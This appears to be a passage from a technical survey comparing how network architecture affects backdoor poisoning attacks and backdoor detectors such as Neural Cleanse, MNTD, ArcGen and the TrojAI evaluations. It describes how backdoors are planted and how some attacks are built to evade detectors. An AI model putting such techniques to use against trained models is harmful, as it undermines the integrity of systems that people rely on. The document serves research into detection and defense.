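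Results also conflict in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on their own data and an attacker controls some of the clients. *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher ASR on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 than on VGG-16 and a vision transformer. *DOPA* (2025) reports a higher ASR on VGG-16 than on ResNet-18, with an average of 99% on VGG-16 across 12 defenses.

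Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of architecture alone. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the ASR and a score for how well a network responds to their trigger. But their attack makes the trigger stronger where this score is higher, so the attack itself produces some of the correlation. The paper's conclusion also describes a different attack from the one in its experiments. The *DOPA* figure measures both how easily the network learns the backdoor and how well the backdoor survives defenses.

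*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong et al., 2020) compared ResNet-50 with NASNet, an architecture found by automated search, and its smaller version, NASNet-Mobile. All three models started from ImageNet weights and were trained with 10% of the target class poisoned. The table gives average ASR (%). Its low-variance trigger is a pattern built from the directions in which the training images vary least.

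| Dataset | Trigger | ResNet-50 | NASNet | NASNet-Mobile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers | Black square | 75 | 65 | 33 |
| Flowers | Square in a random place | 64 | 58 | 15 |
| Flowers | Sine wave | 24 | 18 | 14 |
| Flowers | Low-variance | 26 | 6 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Black square | 74 | 74 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square in a random place | 61 | 53 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sine wave | 90 | 63 | 79 |
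| CIFAR-10 | Low-variance | 55 | 6 | 16 |

ResNet-50 is the most vulnerable or tied in every row, but the order of the other two depends on the trigger and dataset.

To explain their ranking, Pang and colleagues suggest that networks that extract features better also pass the trigger along better, but they didn't test this. The results from Truong and colleagues also count against this explanation. ResNet-50's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 74%, compared with 93% for NASNet, yet its ASR was at least as high for every trigger. However, accuracy is only a rough measure of feature quality.

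### Transfer learning and training from scratch

The disagreement about VGG may partly come from how the researchers trained it. Tran and colleagues trained the whole network from random weights, whereas Abad and colleagues used transfer learning. They started with pretrained ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet models and trained only the last layer and the batch-normalization layers.

Suppose that all layers before the last are frozen. Adding the grid to the frog image changes its hidden features from h to h + d. If the final layer has weights w and a bias b for each class, the network prefers "airplane" to "frog" when

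$$(w_{\text{airplane}} - w_{\text{frog}})\cdot(h+d) + b_{\text{airplane}} - b_{\text{frog}} > 0$$

Training can change w and b but not d, which depends on the frozen layers. If the pretrained filters barely respond to the grid, d is small, and the last layer needs large weights to use it. Those weights can also amplify ordinary differences between clean images and cause errors. A network trained from scratch can also learn filters in its earlier layers that make d larger.

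A ranking from transfer learning therefore partly measures how strongly the pretrained filters happen to respond to a small square. In the experiments, d wasn't completely fixed, because batch normalization can strengthen or weaken individual channels. AlexNet has no batch normalization, so its d couldn't change in this way.

Abad and colleagues conclude that backdoors are easier to install when training from scratch. Pang and colleagues found that training from scratch, rather than retraining a clean model, raised the attack success rate of BadNets from 72% to 77% and that of TrojanNN, which optimizes its trigger to activate chosen neurons, from 92% to 99%. These gains are small, but retraining doesn't freeze most of the network, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of freezing.

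The two VGG results also come from different experimental setups. Tran and colleagues used a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger, took poisoned images from one class at a time, and used a much smaller ResNet than ResNet-152. Training method is a plausible reason for the reversal, but its effect can't be separated from these other differences.

### Spare capacity

Abad and colleagues attribute VGG's vulnerability to its size, arguing that larger networks can encode more patterns from a small part of the data. The table lists how many parameters each network has and how many Abad and colleagues trained, so that readers can check this explanation against the networks' sizes. The counts are for the standard PyTorch versions with ten classes.

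| Network | All parameters | Trained parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 140 million | 52,000 |
| ResNet-152 | 58 million | 172,000 |
| AlexNet | 57 million | 55 million |
| GoogLeNet | 5.6 million | 25,000 |

The idea that larger networks are easier to backdoor fits VGG, the largest network, but not AlexNet. AlexNet is about as large as ResNet-152 and ten times as large as GoogLeNet, yet it was usually the hardest to backdoor. The number of trained parameters explains the results even less well. Abad and colleagues retrained AlexNet's whole classifier because its ASR was close to zero when they trained only the last layer. They therefore trained about 1,000 times as many parameters in AlexNet as in VGG.

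The paper acknowledges that capacity can't be the only reason for AlexNet's resistance and suggests dropout as another. Dropout switches off random activations during training. In AlexNet it comes before the first two fully connected layers, so it also affects the output of the last convolution, while in VGG it comes after them. This might make a small trigger's signal less reliable in AlexNet, but the paper says more experiments are needed to establish the cause.

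*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) addresses whether a backdoor can exist, rather than how it is learned. It defines memorization capacity as, roughly, the number of extra sets of inputs that a family of classifiers can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary data correctly. These sets must lie outside the ordinary data, as images with a strange grid do. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is above zero for the triggers available to the attacker, and that no attack can succeed if it is zero. If the capacity is at least k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

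Suppose, for example, that a classifier takes two inputs. In ordinary images, the first input is between −3 and 3, the second is 0, and the label depends on the sign of the first. A classifier that adds the first input to five times the second makes no mistakes on these images. But a trigger that sets the second input to 1 adds 5 to the score, so every triggered image gets the positive label. If the classifier could use only the first input, this trigger would have no effect.

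All five networks in the comparison by Huang and colleagues learned the BadNets trigger with an ASR of 100%, so all of them had enough capacity for it. The theorems don't show which network would need the fewest poisoned images, or where in the network the backdoor would form during training.

Experiments also give little support to the simple rule that larger networks are easier to attack. NASNet-Mobile had a higher ASR than the full-size NASNet in three of the eight rows of the earlier table. In image-generating diffusion models, *BadBlocks* (2025) found that the strength of a backdoor didn't rise with the number of parameters the attack changed.

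### Skip connections

Skip connections are the component that has been tested most directly. *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) multiplied the skip connections in ResNet-18 by a factor γ, so that each block computed F(x) + γx instead of F(x) + x. A γ of 1 leaves the block unchanged, and a γ of 0 removes the skip connection.

Using a small γ throughout training hardly changed the ASR or clean accuracy. The network could therefore learn the backdoor without strong skip connections, as one would expect given that attacks succeed on VGG, which has none. Similarly, when Pang and colleagues halved the gradients passing through skip connections during training, the ASR of an attack that optimizes the trigger and network together rose by less than two percentage points.

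Weakening the connections after training had a much larger effect. When Yang and colleagues reduced γ in some layers of ResNet-18, the ASR fell faster than clean accuracy. They then removed the skip connection in the layer that seemed most important for the backdoor. The table shows clean accuracy / ASR (%) before and after the removal, without further training.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | Traffic signs, before | Traffic signs, after |
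| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 92.0 / 97.0 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 98.3 / 95.4 | 97.6 / 0.7 |
| Blended patch | 90.9 / 83.1 | 21.6 / 0.0 | 98.7 / 87.5 | 88.0 / 25.1 |
| Clean-label | 92.2 / 100.0 | 18.7 / 0.0 | 96.8 / 66.4 | 88.4 / 6.4 |
| WaNet | 91.5 / 96.8 | 12.8 / 0.0 | 96.4 / 77.5 | 22.4 / 0.0 |

On CIFAR-10, removing the connection also destroyed normal classification, so we can learn little about the backdoor from the drop in ASR. The BadNets result on traffic signs is more informative. There, the removal almost eliminated the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, so the backdoor in that network relied on the connection far more than normal classification did.

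The results of the two kinds of test are consistent if skip connections influence which path the backdoor takes but aren't necessary for learning it. A ResNet and a VGG could then have the same attack success rate even though the trigger's signal develops at different depths. This difference might affect detectors that read one fixed layer. But Yang and colleagues didn't run those detectors on their modified networks, so the link to detection is still a guess.

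### Normalization, receptive field and pooling

These three components could also affect a backdoor, but the evidence here comes from calculations rather than experiments that changed one of them.

Batch normalization can make a weak response to a trigger much easier to use. Suppose a channel outputs a for triggered images and 0 for clean ones, and that a share p of the training images is poisoned. The channel's mean is pa and its standard deviation is a√(p(1−p)). After batch normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the output for a triggered image is

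$$\frac{a-pa}{a\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The original strength a cancels out, so with 5% poisoning the triggered images get a value of about 4.4 and the clean images about −0.2, however weak the original response was. The effect is smaller in a real network because the channel also responds to clean content, and the divisor includes that variation too.

Batch normalization could therefore help explain why AlexNet is hard to backdoor. It is less useful for explaining the differences among the five CIFAR networks, which all have it, although its position within the block could still matter.

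The receptive field is the part of the image that can affect one activation. A single 3-by-3 convolution covers a patch three pixels wide, so every network can respond to a trigger of that size at an early layer. Covering a larger pattern takes more layers. In the CIFAR version of VGG-16, the receptive field is as wide as the whole 32-pixel image by the sixth convolution. In ResNet-18, it reaches that width at the eleventh. Both networks have several layers after that, so both are deep enough to respond to a full-image trigger. The receptive field could affect the depth at which a network recognizes such a trigger, though a network often needs only part of the trigger to recognize it.

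Pooling affects training as well as the final features. Maximum pooling sends the whole gradient to the position with the strongest response, while GoogLeNet's average over 64 positions gives each one only 1/64 of it. Results from ABL suggest that this doesn't make GoogLeNet slow to learn a patch in one corner, though one might expect it to.

### How fast the network learns the trigger

ABL ranks images by their early loss, so its AUROC is also a rough measure of how quickly a network learns the trigger compared with ordinary images. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues measured AUROCs from 73% on MobileNetV2 to 98% on GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet learned the trigger relatively early, despite its averaging.

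The difference was even larger on traffic signs, with 98% on GoogLeNet and 40% on PreActResNet-101. The final ASR was 100% in all these cases, so it doesn't show how differently the networks learned the backdoor.

These values compare how fast a network learns the trigger with how fast it learns clean images. A low value could mean that the network learns the trigger slowly or that it learns clean images quickly. It may also depend on the learning rate and other settings. The values therefore show that the networks learned differently under this training schedule, but not which component was responsible.

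Learning speed could also explain why architecture matters most when few training images are poisoned. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, a batch of 128 images contains an average of 0.64 poisoned ones. Abad and colleagues used 20 epochs, so each network trained on each of the 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images 20 times. A network that needs more examples may not fully learn the trigger in that time. With four times as many poisoned images, slow and fast networks could both reach a high ASR.

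Adding a component to a network can change where it first learns the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a shortcut branch meant to learn the poisoned images early in training. Even when an attacker optimized the trigger to avoid this branch, the branch still learned the poisoned images first, and the defended model's ASR was 0.01%. This supports the idea that networks tend to learn triggers through an easy path when one is available. But the branch was designed for this purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary skip connections or Inception branches have the same effect.

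### Equal ASR, different backdoors

Two networks can have the same ASR even if one responds to the trigger much more strongly, since a 51% probability for the target class counts as much as 99.9%.

Suppose that a frog adds 4 to the "frog" logit, and that the grid adds 5 to the "airplane" logit in network A and 12 in network B. Both networks classify the triggered frog as an airplane. Now blend it equally with a ship, as STRIP does, and assume for simplicity that every contribution is halved and that there are only three classes:

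| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction for the triggered frog | Airplane | Airplane |
| Logits for the triggered blend (airplane, frog, ship) | 2.5, 2, 2 | 6, 2, 2 |
| Entropy of the triggered blend | 1.54 bits | 0.26 bits |
| Entropy of the same blend without the trigger | 1.28 bits | 1.28 bits |

STRIP treats low entropy as suspicious, so it correctly ranks the triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one on network B, but does the reverse on network A. Real networks don't combine images this simply, but a similar effect could explain why STRIP scores below 50% on two of the traffic-sign models.

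In Pang and colleagues' tests on a single dataset, TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor, which works on the network's hidden features, both had an ASR of about 100%. At a false positive rate of 5%, STRIP detected 13% of the triggered inputs for TrojanNN and 91% for Latent Backdoor. These are two attacks rather than two architectures, so the example shows only that ASR doesn't determine how detectable a backdoor is.

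There is also some evidence that different architectures store the same attack differently. Truong and colleagues continued training their backdoored flower classifiers on a small clean dataset. The ASR of the black square fell from 75% to 8% on ResNet-50, but from 65% to 18% on NASNet. The NASNet backdoor was weaker at first but more persistent, which one would not expect from the original ASRs. Differences in how the two networks respond to fine-tuning could also have contributed to this result.

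### Unequal ASR

A weak backdoor can make a detector look bad even when the architecture stays the same. The experiments by Tran and colleagues with 250 poisoned images on ResNet show this clearly:

| ASR before removal | Number of backdoors | Poisoned images that Spectral Signatures missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 85% | 2 | 24 and 57 |
| 85% to 90% | 4 | 1 to 14 |
| Above 95% | 12 | 0 or 1 |

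Their VGG results follow the same pattern. Of 500 poisoned images, the method missed 9 to 23 in the three cases with an ASR below 90%, and at most one in the 13 cases above 95%. A likely reason is that a network that has only partly learned the trigger separates poisoned images from clean ones less clearly in its features. If one architecture had an ASR of 80% and another 99%, someone comparing them could mistake this effect for a weakness of the detector on the first architecture.

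This problem affects the clean-label attack in the study by Huang and colleagues, which had a much lower ASR on GoogLeNet (53.6%) than on the other four networks. Imagine a detector for new images that always recognizes a trigger when it changes the prediction, and guesses when it doesn't. Its AUROC would be 100% on a network with an ASR of 100%, but on GoogLeNet it would be about

$$0.536 \times 100\% + 0.464 \times 50\% = 76.8\%$$

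The detector would lose 23 points even though it recognized working backdoors just as well. The calculation doesn't apply directly to training images, because the network can learn the correct label of a clean-label image without using the trigger. But the GoogLeNet result can't show how a detector would handle a successful clean-label attack on that network.

Poisoning more of GoogLeNet's training images might raise its ASR to match the other networks, but it would also change the proportion of poisoned images in the target class, which directly affects Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering. The BadNets comparison doesn't require this adjustment because the ASR was equal at the same poisoning rate, although the networks may still have learned the trigger in different ways.

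## Does the architecture matter when a whole model is inspected?

Detectors that judge a whole model usually have no access to its training images. Architecture has a large effect on some of them, especially those that learn from example networks. One such detector, MNTD, averages 84% AUROC on architectures in its training set and 61% on unseen ones. (AUROC here compares models instead of images.) Yet TrojAI, a large US government program, found that architecture hardly affected its best detectors in several rounds of testing. At least some of the TrojAI teams could train on the same architectures they were tested on, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

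### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the network. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method of this kind, takes some clean images and searches, for each class t, for a pattern Δ and a mask m that together push all the images into that class. The search minimizes

$$\sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

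The first term falls as more images get the label t, and the second keeps the mask small. In a clean network, getting images of frogs, ships and dogs labeled as airplanes should require a large change. If an attacker has planted the grid trigger, a patch about the size of the grid should be enough.

Neural Cleanse then checks whether the smallest mask is an outlier. If s is the list of mask sizes, one per class, the anomaly index is

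$$\frac{|\min(s)-\text{med}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{med}(|s-\text{med}(s)|)}$$

where med is the median. An index above 2 means that the network probably has a backdoor. These invented mask sizes for three backdoored networks show how the architecture could affect the result:

| Network | Airplane mask | Masks for the other nine classes | Anomaly index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85, 90 | 5.5 |
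| B | 58 | 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85, 90 | 1.4 |
| C | 12 | 20, 35, 50, 65, 75, 85, 100, 120, 140 | 1.2 |

Neural Cleanse detects the backdoor only in network A. In B, the search converges on a larger pattern instead of the small trigger. In C, it finds the trigger, but the masks of the clean classes vary so much in size that a small one isn't an outlier.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested Neural Cleanse on four large networks in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. For each network and dataset, they trained one clean model and one backdoored model. The trigger was a white shape covering 3.5% of the image, which Neural Cleanse should find easily. The attack success rate was above 99% in every case.

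| Network | Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 39.0 million | Both models judged correctly | Both flagged |
| ResNet-101 | 101 | 42.5 million | Neither flagged | Both flagged |
| Inception-v4 | 150 | 41.2 million | Neither flagged | Neither flagged |
| ResNeXt-152 | 152 | 33.2 million | Neither flagged | Neither flagged |

Neural Cleanse distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight pairs. Qiu and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks' depth. On the deeper networks, the reconstructed patterns looked more like images of the target class than like the white trigger, as in network B above. Parameter count can't be the reason, since ResNeXt-152 has the fewest parameters.

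But detection also failed on VGG-19 with traffic signs, so it can fail even when a network isn't very deep. Each case had only one pair of models, so some of the failures could also be due to chance.

The number of classes also matters. With only two, both masks are equally far from the median, so the anomaly index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Qiu and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse can therefore never flag a two-class model, whatever its architecture.

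ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) starts from single neurons instead of classes. It changes one neuron's activation while holding the rest of the layer fixed and marks the neuron as suspicious if the score of one class rises sharply. Then it searches for a trigger that exploits the neuron and flags the network if this trigger succeeds on more than 88% of images.

On clean CIFAR-10 models, the best trigger that ABS found succeeded 58% of the time on VGG-16 and 21% on ResNet-18. Qiu and colleagues then planted backdoors while letting each weight move by at most 0.01, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons. The backdoored models scored 56% on VGG-16 and 22% on ResNet-18, so the architecture changed the score far more than the backdoor did. This attack is designed to break ABS's assumption that a few neurons carry the backdoor. The large difference between the clean models is more worrying,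 because ABS uses the same 88% threshold for both architectures.

### Learning from example networks

To use Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) or Universal Litmus Patterns (ULPs), a defender trains hundreds or thousands of example networks, some clean and some backdoored, and then trains another model, called a meta-classifier, to tell them apart.

The meta-classifier uses each network's outputs on the same set of artificial images, called queries, rather than the network's weights. With ten queries and ten classes, that gives 100 numbers per network. Training adjusts the queries along with the meta-classifier, so that clean and backdoored networks respond to them differently. To check a new network, the defender only has to run the queries through it and score the outputs.

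These detectors may not transfer well between architectures, even though outputs have the same format on all of them. The queries don't resemble ordinary photographs, and two clean networks that agree on almost every photograph can still respond very differently to a query.

Suppose clean ResNets give "airplane" a probability of 10% on some query and backdoored ResNets give it 40%. A cutoff of 25% separates them. If the values for MobileNets are 50% and 80%, the same cutoff flags all of them, including the clean ones. The AUROC on MobileNets would still be 100%, because every backdoored MobileNet scores higher than every clean one. An AUROC near 50% on a new architecture is therefore a more serious failure than a badly placed cutoff.

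MNTD can also flag a clean model as backdoored because it is well trained. MNTD's example networks are trained only briefly to save time. Qiu and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and trained the clean CIFAR-10 test models for eight epochs instead of four. MNTD's AUROC fell from 96% to about 50% because the better-trained clean models got higher suspicion scores.

They then tested MNTD on 40 fully trained VGG-11 models, half of them backdoored. The AUROC was 43%, and it fell to 13% when the clean models were trained for twice as many epochs as the backdoored ones. VGG-11 was a new architecture for MNTD, but the earlier test shows that longer training alone could cause a drop like this.

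BProm, the model detector from *Prompting the Unseen*, learns a visual prompt for the suspect network. The prompt is a change to the input that lets the network classify images from a different dataset, and BProm treats low accuracy on that dataset as a sign of a backdoor. Architecture could affect this accuracy too, if clean networks of some architectures adapt to new datasets less easily than others.

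### Seen and unseen architectures

In *ARCGEN*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether learned detectors transfer to new architectures, in experiments covering 16,896 models. This is a different team from the one that weakened skip connections in ResNet-18.

In the main experiment, the defender trains 256 clean and 256 backdoored models on each of three architectures: ResNet-18, SENet18 (a similar network that also learns how much weight to give each channel) and a simple network with a few convolutional layers. The attacker uses these three plus MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, which the detector was not trained on. Attacker and defender train on separate parts of each dataset.

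The table shows the unweighted mean of the paper's AUROC scores (%) across BadNets and Blend attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. ArcGen is the paper's own detector.

| Detector | Seen architectures | Unseen architectures | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNTD | 83.9 | 61.1 | 22.8 |
| ULPs | 74.0 | 55.0 | 19.0 |
| ArcGen | 94.7 | 83.7 | 11.0 |

On traffic signs, MNTD's AUROC against BadNets was at least 87% on all three seen architectures and at most 57% on the unseen ones. The backdoors in the traffic-sign test models averaged 99.6% ASR, so weak backdoors can't explain the drop. The CIFAR-10 results are less clear, because the average ASR was 87.7% and the paper doesn't break it down by architecture.

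The three unseen architectures might also be harder. Yang and colleagues repeated the traffic-sign test with eight different sets of training architectures, which helps check this. Two of the sets include ResNet-18 and SENet18 and differ only in that one has MobileNetV2 in place of the simple network.

| Tested on | MNTD, simple network in training set | MNTD, MobileNetV2 in training set | ArcGen, simple network in training set | ArcGen, MobileNetV2 in training set |
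| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple network | 96.8 | 53.2 | 99.4 | 89.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 56.8 | 88.2 | 94.4 | 98.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.6 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 98.7 |
| SENet18 | 86.8 | 91.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 51.7 | 81.6 | 84.0 | 95.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 51.7 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 |

Swapping one training architecture for another turned the simple network from MNTD's easiest test case into its hardest, and raised MNTD's score on MobileNetV2 by 31 points. This is the best evidence that training a detector on an architecture matters. If MobileNetV2 were just hard to inspect, changing the training set should not have helped this much.

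Scores on ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 also rose a lot, although neither was in either training set. Across all eight training sets, ArcGen scored at least 73% on EfficientNet-B0 when MobileNetV2 was included and at most 62% when it wasn't. A plausible reason is that both networks, like ShuffleNetV2, rely on depthwise convolutions. A detector may need training on a similar architecture, but not the exact one. Yang and colleagues leave the effect of different combinations of training architectures to future work.

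Training on more architectures doesn't always help. ArcGen did better on ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 after training on two architectures (ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2) than after training on three (the simple network, SENet18 and ResNet-18).

### How ArcGen tries to remove the architecture

ArcGen uses queries, as MNTD does, but passes the outputs through two extra fully connected layers before they reach the meta-classifier. These alignment layers turn the raw outputs into features meant to keep information about the backdoor and discard information about the architecture. ArcGen trains the layers and the queries together, using three losses.

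The target loss rewards telling clean models from backdoored ones, as in any learned detector.

The distribution-level alignment loss uses a small network, the architecture discriminator, which predicts from the features which architecture they came from, such as ResNet-18 or SENet18. ArcGen adjusts the queries and alignment layers to make the discriminator fail, so the distribution-level loss is the discriminator's loss with the sign reversed.

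The sample-level alignment loss compares backdoored models that have the same trigger and target class but different architectures. For example, if a grid trigger makes both a ResNet-18 and a SENet18 predict "airplane", the loss reduces the cosine distance between the two models' features. This step runs every fifth epoch.

During training, Yang and colleagues also set some of the example models' weights to zero at random, which they call architecture randomization. This makes the models' behavior more varied without changing their layout.

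They removed these parts one at a time to measure their effects. The table shows the AUROC (%) against BadNets on traffic signs.

| Version | ResNet-18 (seen) | MobileNetV2 (unseen) | All six architectures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ArcGen | 97.6 | 94.4 | 87.0 |
| No sample-level loss | 97.8 | 93.5 | 86.0 |
| No distribution-level loss | 96.9 | 89.2 | 83.8 |
| Neither alignment loss | 85.4 | 59.1 | 73.6 |
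| No architecture randomization | 96.6 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Alignment layers moved into the detector | 52.9 | 59.2 | 53.8 |

Either alignment loss alone gives ArcGen most of its benefit, but with neither, it performs about as badly as MNTD on MobileNetV2. The extra layers alone therefore don't explain its success.

In the last row's version, the alignment losses act directly on the network's raw outputs, and the detector fails even on architectures it has seen. Yang and colleagues found that its training didn't converge properly. This shows that the alignment losses need the extra layers to work. MNTD, a learned detector without such layers, detects backdoors well on seen architectures, so not every learned detector needs them.

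The paper's improvement of "up to 42.5%" is a difference in percentage points. It comes from the Blend attack on traffic signs with MobileNetV2, where MNTD has an AUROC of 54.6% and ArcGen has 97.1%. ArcGen's smallest gain over MNTD on an unseen architecture is under one point, for BadNets on handwritten digits with ShuffleNetV2.

ArcGen's average still drops by 11 points on unseen architectures. A drop is expected because the discriminator only learns to tell the training architectures apart, so features that hide the difference between ResNet-18 and SENet18 may still reveal that a network is an EfficientNet.

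Yang and colleagues also tried to build backdoors that defeat this approach by tying the backdoors' features closely to the architecture. These attacks failed, with an ASR near zero, and the researchers conclude that most backdoor features don't depend on the architecture. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one failed attack on five sets of three models, because another way of training the backdoor might have worked.

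Training the detector on more architectures takes a lot of compute. Producing the example models for three architectures took 48 hours on eight GPUs, so each further architecture would add about 16 hours. The defender also has to retrain the detector for a task with a different number of classes.

### Some architectures are harder even without training

Yang and colleagues also tested MM-BD, a detector that doesn't learn from example models, so the distinction between seen and unseen architectures doesn't apply to it. For each class, it looks for the largest possible margin between that class's logit and the highest other logit. An unusually large margin for one class suggests a backdoor.

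On CIFAR-10, MM-BD, which needs no training, had an AUROC of about 94% on ResNet-18 and SENet18, but only 58% on MobileNetV2 and 45% on EfficientNet-B0. The networks that the learned detectors had not seen were difficult for MM-BD too, so some of the drop on unseen architectures in the main experiment may occur because those architectures are harder to inspect.

The difficulty also depends on the data. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, MM-BD scored 88% on MobileNetV2, higher than on ResNet-18. On three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, it scored between 47% and 53%, close to guessing. ArcGen scored 80% to 88% on the same transformers after training only on convolutional networks.

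### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI program in 2020. In a series of competitions, research teams submitted detectors and government evaluators tested them on hidden models. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. Their tasks include image classification, object detection, language and malware detection.

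To find out which properties of a model made detection difficult, the evaluators analyzed each round in three steps:

1. They kept only the detectors that did well overall. By default, this meant an AUROC of at least 85%, a cross-entropy (a measure of error in the predicted probabilities) below 0.5, and results for more than half of the models.
2. For each detector, they trained a decision tree to predict which models it would judge correctly, using properties such as the architecture, the number of classes and the type of trigger.
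3. They calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each property changes the tree's prediction on average.

For image classification in February 2021 (Round 4), architecture had an average effect of 0.5 percentage points, while the share of images containing the trigger had an effect of 8.4 points. Architecture also had an effect of at most 2 points in both object-detection rounds and several language rounds.

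The image-classification round of September 2022 (Round 11) looks different when broken down by team. Reese and colleagues again describe the sensitivity to architecture as low, but they list these average accuracies (%) for the three teams with the most variation:

| Team | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICSI-2 | 76.5 | 87.8 | 83.1 |
| Perspecta-IUB | 67.2 | 95.1 | 77.4 |
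| TrinitySRITrojAI | 83.8 | 83.3 | 75.7 |

Perspecta-IUB's detectors were 28 points more accurate on ResNet-50 than on MobileNetV2, while TrinitySRITrojAI's did about equally well on both. Architecture clearly mattered for some detectors in this round, but averaging the results across teams hides the effect.

In the question-answering round of August 2023 (Round 15), architecture was one of the more important properties. The detectors judged 74.1% of models based on TinyRoBERTa correctly, compared with 87.7% of all other models. Accuracy was highest on MobileBERT, at 93.8%, almost 20 points above TinyRoBERTa, and works out at about 82% for the remaining models.

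The stated margin of error for TinyRoBERTa, about 3 points either way, is probably too small. The calculation assumes that the 800 verdicts are independent, but they come from running ten detectors on the same 80 models. If the detectors tend to misclassify the same models, the true margin could be closer to 10 points.

Network depth had no consistent effect in TrojAI. Among networks that detect malicious PDF files, those with seven or more layers were harder to judge, with an accuracy of 83% compared with 90% for shallower ones. Among networks that detect malicious Android apps, those with fewer than five layers were harder to judge, with an accuracy of 87% compared with 95% for deeper ones.

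TrojAI results also give some reason to doubt that deep networks defeat trigger inversion in general. In the August 2020 round, a trigger-inversion detector from Purdue University had an AUROC of 91%. NIST's *image classification aug2020* (2020), the documentation for that round, lists more than 20 architectures, including ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2. The detector could have failed on a few of them, but it would be hard to reach 91% overall if it failed on every deep network. Neural Cleanse's problems may be specific to its search method or its outlier test.

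Weight analysis, the other main approach in TrojAI, looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights. Reese and colleagues report that it works best on small models and gets much worse on large, complex ones, where the traces become too faint to detect. If a backdoor noticeably changes 1,000 weights, for example, those weights make up 0.1% of a network with a million weights but 0.001% of one with 100 million.

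The starting weights matter as well as size. When the program's attackers started from pretrained models instead of random weights, the weights changed little during training. The models therefore differed less from each other in ways unrelated to the backdoors, which made some backdoors easier to find by weight analysis.

### Does the theory of detectability include architecture?

One of the TrojAI teams, from Indiana University, worked out what makes a backdoor detectable in principle. They measure the distance d between the task that a benign model performs and the task that a backdoored one performs, using total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two tasks can give to the same event. A larger distance makes detection easier. For an idealized backdoor,

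$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(B)\;\le\; d\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B)$$

Pr(B) is the share of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger would activate the backdoor. β measures the weight the backdoored task gives triggered inputs relative to their clean originals, and κ measures how much rarer triggered inputs are than those originals in ordinary data. Δ is the difference in labels on triggered inputs, and Z normalizes the probabilities so they sum to 1.

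Suppose that triggered images almost never occur naturally, so κ is very large, and that β is 0.05. If the trigger works on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Pr(B) is 0.9 and d is about 0.043. If it works only on frogs, Pr(B) is 0.1 and d is about 0.005. The model with the frog-only backdoor is much closer to a benign model, so its backdoor should be harder to find.

Architecture doesn't appear in this formula. Two networks that behave identically on every input have the same distance from a benign model, even if their architectures differ.

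But real networks don't learn exactly the backdoor the attacker intended. Some respond to patterns that only resemble the trigger, which raises Pr(B), and some also change their output on a few inputs without a trigger. If architectures differ in these side effects, the same poisoned data could produce backdoors that are easier to detect in some architectures than in others. The theory allows for this but doesn't predict which architectures would be worst.

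### Why the two sets of results differ

The most important difference is probably whether the detectors were tested on architectures they had been trained on. NIST's *image classification sep2022* (2022), the documentation for Round 11, states that the hidden test models came from an "identical generating distribution" to the public training models. Both sets therefore used ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer, so a meta-classifier trained on the public models was tested on the same architectures. Yang and colleagues also found fairly good results when they tested MNTD on architectures used in its training.

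Tests across rounds support this explanation. When the evaluators ran detectors from three early image rounds on models from all three, some did well only on the round they were built for. One team's Round 3 detectors, for example, scored well on Round 3 but poorly on Rounds 2 and 4. Another team's detectors carried over better with each round. These tests can't isolate architecture because the rounds differed in other ways too, and unfamiliar triggers or training methods could have caused some of the failures.

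Selecting the best detectors also makes architecture look less important. A detector with an AUROC of 99% on two architectures and 50% on a third would average 83%, so it would probably miss the 85% cutoff and be left out of the analysis.

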